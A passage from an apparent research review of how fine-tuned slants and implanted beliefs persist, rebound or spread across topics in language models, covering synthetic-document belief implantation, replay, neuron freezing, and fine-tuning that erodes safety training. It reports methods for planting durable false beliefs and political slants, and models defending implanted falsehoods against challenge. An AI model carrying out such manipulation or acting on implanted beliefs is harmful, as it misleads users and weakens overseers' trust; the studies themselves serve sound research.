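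One of the two predictions the researchers tested was "resistance", meaning that it is easier to move a model back along its training path than forward. They split each of three datasets into thirds, fine-tuned three Llama base models on them, and saved a version after each third. Every version then answered new prompts. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers produced a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it isn't a pure measure of resistance.

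"Rebound" means that a model pushed further from its starting point returns to it faster. To test this, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started with better scores than those with less, but their scores fell faster after a little negative training and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were near their pretraining behaviour. Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

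But negative reviews directly teach a model to be negative. Some of the decline would happen even in a model with no tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour, so a better test would use unrelated data for the second round of training.

### Later tests of rebound

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to give safe answers, using four datasets that ranged from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. With both kinds of data, the models that had learned from narrower examples lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared them at the same level of safety.

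Their theory tracks the probability that a model gives the kind of answer it was taught. In a simplified case, the model's own contribution to the next change, which they call the rebound force, is

$$-\pi^{+}C^{+}+\pi^{-}C^{-}$$

π⁺ is the probability of the trained kind of answer and π⁻ the probability of any other kind. C⁺ and C⁻ are sums of squared probabilities, which are high when the model concentrates on a few wordings. Suppose 80% of a model's answers oppose immigration and C⁻ is 0.1. The force is −0.38 if those answers are nearly identical and C⁺ is 0.5, but only −0.06 if they are varied and C⁺ is 0.1. An opinion taught through varied examples should therefore last longer.

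Pretraining doesn't appear directly in this expression. If both kinds of answer are equally varied, the expression gives a pull towards an even split, wherever the model started. So an opinion can weaken under further training even if nothing pulls it specifically towards the base model's opinion. But Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size, and their theory covers only SFT on limited data.

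They also found that rebound works in both directions. Models that had learned harmful behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of benign training. But when the researchers repeated the original training on models whose scores had returned to the baseline, the models relearned the behaviour faster if the first round had been longer. A slanted model that gives its old answers again may therefore be easy to slant a second time.

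Some ordinary examples undo earlier training more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruct models on 3,000 harmless examples from a public dataset. One condition used the examples with the largest gradients, roughly those that call for the biggest changes to the weights. Many of these were tasks with short answers, unlike the models' usual long replies. After this training, attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B's safety training succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% after training on examples with moderate gradients and 2.1% before any fine-tuning on the dataset. The large-gradient examples also left the models closer to their base versions than the moderate-gradient examples did. Bach and colleagues describe this as only preliminary support for elasticity, because the gradients pointed only weakly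 toward the base model.

### Where would a slanted model return to?

These experiments dealt with safety and sentiment. For political opinions, returning to pretraining could differ from returning to the usual chatbot answer. Base models mostly score near the political centre, although their answers are noisy. If elasticity pulls a model towards its base version, a model trained to lean right should drift back towards the centre, not the left, and the left lean of ordinary instruct models should also fade under further training.

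In the invented immigration example from the first section, the base model opposed immigration in 45% of its answers, the instruct model in 18% and the slanted model in 80%. If unrelated training brought the slanted model down to 45%, that would fit a return to the opinion from pretraining. If it brought the model down to 25%, the drop below 45% would need another explanation, such as a return toward the instruct model's default.

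The rule about dataset sizes might predict both outcomes, one after the other. Olmo 3's instruct version was trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples. A slant taught with 10,000 examples used about 1/220 as much data, so it should fade first and leave the instruct model's left lean, which would then fade much more slowly towards the centre. This calculation is very rough, since most of the 2.2 million examples have nothing to do with politics.

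None of the rebound experiments above tested a political slant in this way. Such a test would also need a control, because a slanted model that becomes neutral after training on WildChat, for instance, may have picked up that dataset's neutrality rather than returned to its old opinion.

### Trained values after further training

Some 2026 studies have tested values, which are closer to political opinions than safety rules or film reviews are. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to show more compassion for animals. One version learned from documents, such as institutional reports that presented concern for animal welfare as normal and useful. Another learned from questions paired with compassionate answers. The researchers then gave both versions ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. They tested the models with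 26 questions and used another model to judge the answers.

| Ordinary examples afterwards | Score after documents | Score after question–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage had almost disappeared after 5,000 ordinary examples. But those examples raised the score of the model in the second column by 11 points, so the test must partly measure something other than a lesson about animals. The lost advantage therefore may not mean that the document-trained model forgot its compassion. The table also has no model that went through only the ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much of the final 52% comes from the earlier lessons.

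Some effect of the documents lasted. In a separate comparison, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after ordinary instruction training. The comparison between documents and question–answer pairs is uneven, because the document-trained model learned from about 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other from only 0.19 million. The documents may have worked better at first because there was more text.

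The subject of later training seems to affect whether a trained opinion lasts. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that training an 8B model for general helpfulness significantly weakened its compassion for animals, while training it on code preserved it, and the same pattern appeared with GRPO. A plausible reason is that helpfulness training changes how the model responds to people's requests, and those responses also express its values, while training on code mostly doesn't change them. If the same is true of politics, a political slant would be more likely to survive further training on code than further training for helpfulness.

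The timing of the original training may matter too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues (2025) found lasting effects from documents about well-behaved AI, but they started with base models instead of instruct models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3 32B. One was trained on a behaviour through SFT alone, and the other was trained on documents about the intended behaviour before SFT. The second version lost much less of the behaviour during later benign training. The comparison used a single training run, so the result is only suggestive.

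*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduced the desired values at the start of pretraining. After post-training, the researchers trained the models on 60,000 chemistry education examples. Scores for the values fell in every model, but those trained on the values from the start still scored higher than the others. Adding only 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training restored performance in all the models. A company could presumably preserve a political slant with the same technique, known as replay, by mixing some of the slanted examples into each later round of training.

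In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models pretrained on good and bad examples in different orders gave similarly good answers after fine-tuning, but prompts designed to draw out bad answers worked better on some of them than on others. Two models with similar scores on plain political questions may therefore differ in how easily they return to an older stance.

### Belief depth

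There is better evidence that training can give a model durable claims about facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, introduced the idea of belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They used three criteria:

- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in related tasks, even when nobody mentions it.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps asserting the claim under scrutiny and argument.
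- **Internal representation:** the model's internal activity resembles its activity for true statements.

One of their false claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 232°C), when the usual temperature is nearer 350°F. To test whether the model applied the claim in other contexts, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had only memorised a sentence about cakes might repeat it on request but still set the oven to 350°F.

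The researchers compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims. They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the best one. They also tried an editing method that alters specific associations in the weights. Synthetic document fine-tuning, in which another model writes many articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the claim as true, worked best. For each claim, the researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts so that it wouldn't mention the claim everywhere.

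Prompts and documents both did well on generality, but their results differed when the models were challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text based on the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince Claude that it was wrong.

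Prompting probably fails because it leaves the weights unchanged. The model still has everything it learned about baking, and an objection makes that knowledge more relevant to the next answer. Training on documents changes the weights and also gives the model supporting material, such as reasons and consequences, that it can use to defend the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were important for generality and that paraphrases of the claim worked less well, which fits this explanation.

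Document training was much less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to check a text about it. Longer reasoning didn't generally help models recover the truth, though. In a test of six claims, it had almost no effect on how often Qwen3 32B asserted them.

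The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A standard probe usually classified both prompted and document-trained claims as true. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from real facts. It identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods. Even when the probe finds a difference, that difference may reflect the documents' unusual style rather than their falsehood.

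### A model that accepts claims from its prompt

Document training normally requires a separate run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any claim inside a special tag in its system prompt. Each training document came after a tag containing the claim that the document supported. They then tested the model on claims that weren't used in this training.

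The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3 8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000, with each tenfold increase in that range adding about 0.1. The number of documents per claim mattered less. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

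Prompts don't have to produce the shallow effect that Slocum and colleagues found, because training can make a model treat part of its prompt more like its own knowledge. But when a user pushed back, the effect was still weaker than that of training on documents about the particular claim. In the test, the user asked whether the model was sure and then said twice that reliable sources disagreed, without giving a detailed argument.

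Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to penalise answers that mentioned the tag. This raised the belief rate and made the model hold its position under push-back more often, though still less often than with document training. But a model could score better on this measure by learning not to mention where it got a claim, so the researchers looked for words such as "false" and "incorrect" in a readout of the model's internal activity. These words showed up about as little for false claims in the tag as for true ones, both before and after the reinforcement learning. That is some evidence against mere concealment, but the readout could miss other ways of representing a falsehood.

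### Adopting a political view or imitating it

Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what ought to happen. A baking temperature can be factually wrong, whereas "the country should admit fewer immigrants" depends partly on what people value. A policy position might be easier to implant than a false fact because the corpus already contains arguments for it, but it might also be harder to defend because the corpus contains many arguments against it.

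Generality and robustness still make sense for opinions. A model with a deep slant toward restricting immigration should express it when drafting a party platform and maintain it when a user objects. The probes are harder to apply to opinions because researchers train them on statements with known answers, and questions about immigration policy have no agreed answers.

In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) asked whether political training goes beyond imitation. They fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B towards five US political positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. The training data included politicians' statements, party manifestos, rankings of political statements, and bills in Congress. They compared the base models, given an explicit political prompt, with the tuned models, tested both with and without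 one.

Training separated the broad political camps much more clearly than prompting did. On the Political Compass Test's economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, the gap between the progressive-left and centrist models was 2.44 points with prompting and 7.38 after training. Neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart. The progressive-left and ordinary left-wing models differed by only 1.03 points after training, which was not statistically significant. Adding a political label to a tuned model's prompt made little difference.

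Imitation could produce results like these, since a model only has to learn the usual answers. The more demanding test asked the models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 bills. The researchers calculated an ideology score from each model's choices and compared it with real members of Congress. They describe a score within one standard deviation of the relevant group's average as a good match. By that standard, 7 of the 15 prompted models and 7 of the 15 tuned models matched. With both training and prompts, 9 did. (The paper's table marks more matches because it uses a looser cut-off than the text describes.)

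Training brought the scores somewhat closer on average, from 1.30 standard deviations away to 1.04. But the models also saw the party of each bill's sponsor, so they could do fairly well by supporting their own side without understanding the policy. The training examples also told the models they had a strong and unwavering ideology, which may have taught them to play a partisan when given such an instruction. The study is good evidence that tuned models can reproduce political patterns across several tasks. It doesn't settle the question in its title, because the researchers didn't argue with the models or train them further.

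### Argument and long conversations

An ordinary model's stance can shift considerably during a conversation without any change to its weights. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* analysed 289 conversations of five turns each. When the simulated user took a side, the model moved from a different position to the user's in 44.0% of conversations. Under direct questioning, models typically started by saying they had no personal opinions, then gradually gave in. Much of the shift was therefore a loss of neutrality rather than a switch between opposing sides.

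Longer contexts can change a model's answers even when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Grok 4's answers to political questions changed by 27.2% after in-depth reading, but only slightly after it researched a topic. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 changed little in either setting. The paper attributes this to their limited ability to learn from long contexts, so stable answers don't always indicate a deep opinion.

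*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied long debates between people and models and found that both changed their stances less often as the conversation went on. After about 20 turns, most stances stayed the same. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested whether models' stances on 24 issues changed under four alternative ways of prompting. Mistral changed its stance on 19 of them, but no model changed its stance on the oppression of Palestinians or the blockade of Qatar.

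Since ordinary models give way this often, only a comparison with a control model can show whether a trained slant is unusually weak under argument. The encyclopedia experiment from the previous section comes closest to such a test. Elbouanani and colleagues instructed their simulated users to hold a fixed position and keep trying to persuade the model with three prepared arguments, and the political training text still had a visible effect. But the effect was on how open the models were to users' arguments, so it can't show whether a particular trained opinion would change under argument.

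## Does a slant on one topic spread to other topics?

Training a model to oppose immigration may also change its answers on taxes and guns. During pretraining, the model learned that people who want less immigration often also want lower taxes and looser gun laws. If further training shows it only answers that oppose immigration, it can fit those examples equally well by changing only its answers on immigration or by answering every political question more like a conservative.

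### A thousand answers on one topic

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a slant on one topic spreads to others in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both long obsolete. GPT-4 wrote about 1,000 questions on each of six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race, and science), with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question. The researchers trained each model on one side's answers to a single topic, leaving out questions that touched on the other five, and then tested it on all six.

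GPT-4 labelled the models' written answers as left, right or neutral, and the score for a topic was

$$S = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{left}}$$

where each p is a share of the answers. A model that gives 70% right-leaning, 20% left-leaning and 10% neutral answers scores +0.5.

The score moved in the trained direction on most topics, including those absent from the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. GPT-3.5 also moved further than Llama, and some of its rightward shifts on the economy came close to 2, the largest possible shift.

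Much smaller datasets also had an effect. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender, its scores on race and the economy fell almost to −1, and its score on immigration went from roughly neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers moved its scores on race and the economy clearly to the right but hardly changed its score on immigration. The slant still spread when the researchers mixed 1,000 slanted answers with the 52,000 general examples in Alpaca, so that only about 2% of the data was slanted.

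These shifts are probably larger than ordinary users would have seen. The test prompt called for an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology", which pushed the model to take a side even though neutral was a listed option. A model that has just been trained on a thousand right-leaning answers will tend to choose the right, even if it would stay neutral without that instruction.

GPT-4 may also have been recognising only partisan phrases that the model had picked up in training. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave the models the Political Compass Test and scored it with the usual formula. Left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left, and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right, whatever the training topic. This is fairly convincing evidence for the direction of the spread, but not for its size, because the test also forces a choice.

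### Neurons shared by every topic

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used the data from Chen and colleagues to train a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model on the same topic. They then ran both copies over the same text and compared their neurons, the small units in each layer that output a number (an activation) for every token. The score for neuron i is

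$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}[j]-a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\right)^2}$$

where a is the neuron's activation at token j and T is the number of tokens. A high score means that the neuron behaves very differently in the two copies.

The researchers repeated this for all six topics and selected roughly the top 5% of neurons for each. They called a neuron "general" if it was selected for every topic and "topic-specific" otherwise. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so nearly nine in ten of the selected neurons were general. In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues locate both kinds in the middle and later layers.

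To test whether these neurons affect opinions, the researchers copied their activations from a model trained to lean right into the original model while it was writing. Copying the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mostly moved answers on their own topic.

This suggested a way to limit the spread. Zhang and colleagues froze the general neurons, so that training couldn't change them, and trained the rest of the model on right-leaning answers as before. They measured spread as the typical size of the change (the root mean square) on the five topics outside the training data, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over the six possible training topics, calculated from the paper's results:

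| Model | Ordinary training | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The paper reports that freezing cut the spread by 20% on average, but that figure seems to be the absolute drop of about 0.2 points on the scale. Relative to the original spread, the reduction was larger, between 33% and 40%. The effect was also uneven. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing halved the spread from training on crime but barely reduced the spread from training on science (0.55 to 0.51).

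Most of the spread remained, and freezing more neurons didn't remove it. When the researchers raised the cut-off for the crime-trained Llama from 5% to 25%, spread rose from 0.43 to 0.70. They say this is because a looser cut-off separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the larger set should contain the smaller one, so the original general neurons were still frozen, and training can apparently spread the slant without changing them.

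The comparison with random neurons is also weaker than it looks, because the score favours neurons with large activations. Freezing those might limit any training, political or not. A better control would freeze the neurons that change most when the model trains on something neutral.

### Two hundred economics answers

The training data in these experiments visibly took sides on contested political topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether drier material can have a similar effect. They wrote 200 questions about economics and used right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each. All the answers were in measured academic prose, stayed on economics and could pass a content filter. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth,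 and the balanced one describes the trade-offs.

The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They then asked the copies questions on other subjects, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p and a political dimension k, the shift is

$$\Delta_k(p)=\bar{s}_k(p,m_{\text{tuned}})-\bar{s}_k(p,m_{\text{original}})$$

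where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. Graham and colleagues call the range of subjects with a statistically significant shift the "breadth" of the generalisation.

The slant reached all ten political subjects tested, from criminal justice to cultural taste. The average shift was +0.17 for the left-trained model and −0.19 for the right-trained one, according to the paper's summary. The table below uses the more detailed results, whose averages differ slightly. It also includes two variations: the same economics answers rewritten in ChatGPT's usual tone, and a set of 62 practical questions about business and finance.

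| Training data | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Economics, assistant tone | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Business and finance questions | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

The right-trained academic model shifted most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). Its everyday preferences, such as those about holidays and food, also moved. Its answers to questions about hobbies and puzzles barely changed, which suggests the judge's scores didn't simply reflect a change in writing style.

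All the economics models scored within one percentage point of the original model's 94.6% on GSM8K, a test of school maths, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have noticed nothing wrong.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted a model's answers less as the questions moved away from the training topic, but still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the model's sentiment on questions directly about those subjects, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on other tasks. A slant may therefore spread further when a model learns how someone with certain politics talks than when it learns facts that favour one side.

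### How large is the effect?

The balanced model is the natural control, and it also moved to the right of the original GPT-4.1, by 0.05. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that even balanced economics has right-wing associations. But the model may instead have learned to give even-handed answers on economics and then done the same on other subjects. On economics questions, it scored 0.50, the exact midpoint of the scale, while the original scored 0.54. Either way, measured against the control rather than the original model, the right-leaning answers account for a shift of about −0.15 and the left-leaning ones for about +0.25.

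The size of the effect also depends heavily on the test. In a version with no judge, the models had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions. The balanced model chose the left-coded option 60% of the time, the right-trained model 23% and the left-trained model 84%. The differences are very large, but this was another forced-choice test.

On OpinionQA, the Pew survey test, the effect looks much smaller. Here the measure is how closely a model matches Democrats minus how closely it matches Republicans:

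| Model | Match with Democrats | Match with Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 |
| Balanced | 0.724 | 0.690 | +0.034 |
| Right-trained | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.008 |
| Left-trained | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.072 |

Training on right-leaning economics moved the model's lean from +0.05 to +0.01. That is a tiny change on a scale from −1 to 1, but it removed most of the model's original lean. The right-trained model didn't answer like a Republican; it matched Republicans better than the original model did, but matched Democrats just as well as before. The balanced model also moved closer to both parties, so part of the change may come from less certain answers, which tend to match any varied group of people better.

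The slant also spread unevenly across the survey's topics. The left-trained and right-trained models were 0.24 apart on the 2020 questions about guns, but only 0.01 apart on the questions about race.

Graham and colleagues repeated the training on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with LoRA. In written answers, the left-trained version shifted by +0.09 and the right-trained one by −0.04. The paper describes this as consistent but smaller, and the directions are consistent. However, the balanced version shifted by −0.06, further right than the right-trained one, so the written answers give no evidence that the right-wing slant itself spread. The forced-choice test gives some evidence that it did, since the share of left-coded choices fell by 18 points after right-leaning training and by about 7 after balanced training.

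There is good evidence that narrow training can shift a model's opinions on other subjects, and it is stronger for leftward shifts than for rightward ones. The shifts are typically modest in ordinary answers. Newer models may behave differently, because GPT-4.1 is well behind the leading models of late 2026. The researchers also tested no reasoning models, and reasoning may matter, since the Qwen model that strongly favoured China showed much less of that bias when it reasoned first.

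### Country music, workplace advice and food safety

The spread doesn't require training data about policy. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 casual questions about music, with answers from either a fan of country music or a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop. The country fan's answers shifted the model's views on the ten political subjects by an average of −0.22, slightly more than the right-leaning economics data did, and the other fan's answers shifted them by +0.15. (Both averages are calculated from the paper's results for each subject.) The model trained on the country fan's answers was the only one in the study to end up clearly closer to Republicans than to Democrats on OpinionQA, at −0.06.

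Those answers express more than musical taste, though. One recommends songs for children partly because the lyrics "aren't filthy". Remarks like this reveal something about the speaker's values, so the experiment doesn't show that liking country music is enough on its own.

A second music experiment had less consistent results. The researchers trained one model on answers from a classical music snob and another on answers that defended popular taste. The popular-taste model moved left by 0.16 on average. The classical model's average barely changed, though it moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment. In the slides for their paper, Graham and colleagues say that the mechanism is still unknown, but that the models seem to take on particular personas rather than become right-wing on every topic.

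The most practical example used 50 questions about workplace policy, with answers in the style of a human resources consultant. The average shift was +0.15, about 90% of the shift from the left-leaning economics data. A company could plausibly train a model on such data without any political aim, but the answers weren't politically neutral. They recommended pay audits by gender, criticised orders to return to the office as unfair to carers, and treated misgendering as a possible form of harassment. Surprisingly, the effect extended to subjects such as criminal justice and the environment.

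Graham and colleagues then tested an axis other than left and right. They wrote 100 questions about food safety and answered each in three ways: scientifically, with false wellness claims, and with accurate facts in the voice of a wellness magazine. The judge scored the models from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous). Training on the accurate answers in a wellness voice raised the score by 0.49 on health questions and by 0.55 on architecture and design.

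However, they also raised it by 0.27 on the control questions from the economics experiment, which were about hobbies and puzzles and have little to do with science or pseudoscience. The judge was therefore probably responding in part to the wellness tone, which would inflate the other scores too.

That explanation is less convincing for the results of a separate safety test. The test used 40 prompts in which people describe dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and measured how firmly the model pushed back. The original model scored 0.74 out of 1. Training on accurate facts in a wellness voice lowered the score to 0.58, and training on false wellness claims lowered it to 0.10. The model trained on false claims also lost 16 points on the maths test, the only clear loss of skill in the study. The model trained on right-leaning business advice scored 0.51 on the safety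 test, lower than the model trained on accurate wellness facts, even though its training data had nothing to do with medicine.

### A political slant or weaker safeguards?

Some of the models also gave extreme answers. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views, such as claims about racial inferiority, and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, such as support for revolutionary violence. Many of the prompts were leading questions. They had GPT-4.1 grade the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

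They then singled out eight open questions, which asked only what the model thinks about a group or topic such as immigrants or gay marriage. They sampled 20 answers to each question from every model.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
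| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |

Political slant alone can't explain the scores on the leading prompts. The model trained on right-leaning economics became more willing to produce hard-left content, scoring 0.31 against the original's 0.11. If it had only become more conservative, that score should have fallen. The balanced model became more extreme on both sets, and on the hard-right prompts it matched the right-trained one. Fine-tuning probably weakened the training that normally stops GPT-4.1 from going along with such prompts. Earlier research cited in the paper found that almost any fine-tuning data can do this.

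A later run, with five answers per prompt instead of three and only the hard-right set, showed somewhat more difference between the two models. On the table's scale, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-trained model 0.40. Balanced training alone produced more than half of the increase, and the right-wing slant may account for the rest.

The open questions are better evidence of a slant, because the balanced model gave no extreme answers to them. The right-trained model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, mostly derogatory generalisations about ethnic groups in a detached academic style. But the rate ranged from 70% on one question to zero on the questions about gay marriage and women in leadership. With only eight questions, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 7% to 48%.

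The eight questions are mostly about groups that the far right attacks. None is about billionaires or landlords, where a hard-left model would be more likely to say something extreme. The 1% result for left-leaning training therefore doesn't show that such training is safe.

Rewriting the same right-leaning economics from an academic style into ChatGPT's normal voice reduced extreme answers from 28% to 2%, but it reduced the average political shift only from −0.20 to −0.13. Perhaps the academic style moves the model away from the assistant voice in which it was trained to be careful, while the content causes most of the political slant. If so, a developer could avoid most of the extreme answers and still end up with a slanted model.

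### Predicting and limiting the spread

Developers would like to know about these side effects before they train. Graham and colleagues suggest few-shot prompting as a cheap preview. They put five of the training examples in GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They then compared the result with the fine-tuned model and called the difference between the two shifts "amplification". These averages are calculated from that comparison, which reports slightly different shifts for the fine-tuned models from those above:

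| Method | Shift on economics | Average shift on ten other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Five left-leaning examples in the prompt | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Fine-tuning on left-leaning answers | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Five right-leaning examples in the prompt | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers | −0.26 | −0.21 |

According to the paper, prompting indicates the direction of the spread and fine-tuning pushes it further. This fits the left-leaning case, in which five examples produced nearly three-quarters of the full shift, but not the right-leaning one. With right-leaning examples, the prompted model adopted the slant on economics but showed almost no sign of it on other topics, and it even moved slightly left on criminal justice. A developer who used prompting to predict the effects of fine-tuning would have missed the spread from the economics set that later produced the most extreme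 answers. Prompting also used only five examples, compared with 200 for fine-tuning, so some of the gap may come from the amount of text rather than the method.

Mixing in unrelated data limits the spread better. Graham and colleagues added 200 generic examples about programming, productivity and everyday tasks to the 200 economics answers and trained again. The average shift on other subjects fell to +0.10 for the left-leaning data, about half its previous size. For the right-leaning data it fell to −0.02, and only the environment and science still showed a significant shift. On the hard-right prompts, the right-trained model's score dropped from 0.40 to 0.22, close to the original model's 0.14.

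The researchers suggest that dilution weakens right-leaning training more because that training works against GPT-4.1's existing left lean. This is plausible, but they don't report whether the mixed models were still slanted on economics. Without that result, we can't tell whether mixing is a useful way to keep a slant on its intended topic or just makes the training weaker.

Chen and colleagues found that a slant still spread when it was diluted fifty to one, which seems to contradict this result. But they used 1,000 openly political answers instead of 200 dry ones, trained a much weaker model, and tested it by prompting it for ideology. Any of these could explain the difference. Adding generic data is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not stop a slant from spreading, so a developer would still need to test the finished model on topics outside the training data.

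### Sports teams and tweets

Sometimes narrow training changes political answers without giving them a consistent slant. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on answers to a single question, "What is your favourite sports team?" One copy learned 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states, and the other learned 99 naming teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

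The test asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions, such as support for abortion or for the Republican Party. Terry read the probabilities of the five most likely tokens instead of sampling answers. On eight of the nine questions, the original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number. Both trained models spread their probability much more widely. They sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always gave 9. They often rated support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, while the original gave 5.

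But the two models gave similar answers, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Both models' answers became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. When Terry asked for reasons, some replies contradicted the rating. One, for example, justified a rating of 1 for gay marriage by calling marriage equality a basic human right. Other replies were gibberish, such as a sentence about taco ingredients in answer to a question about abortion.

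Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, or may have become less coherent. A more specific explanation is that the models saw the same question almost a hundred times with a different answer each time, which teaches them to spread their probability over many possible answers. They could easily do the same on a question with ten possible ratings. A useful control would be to train on a hundred different favourite colours or numbers and see whether the political ratings scatter in the same way.

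An experiment from a research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk had the opposite result, a consistent political shift after training on text with almost no political content. The researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o mini rated nearly all the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and rated more of the rest as left-leaning than right-leaning. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass Test. The effect was smaller but still present when half of the training text was in Wallace's original wording.

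The two experiments may have had different results because their texts reveal different amounts about the apparent author. A list of teams is weak evidence of its author's politics, since people of all politics support teams from both regions. Trump's style is strongly associated with one famous man, whose views on many subjects the model has already learned. If that is the reason, the Trump result may not apply to writing styles that aren't linked to someone so well known.

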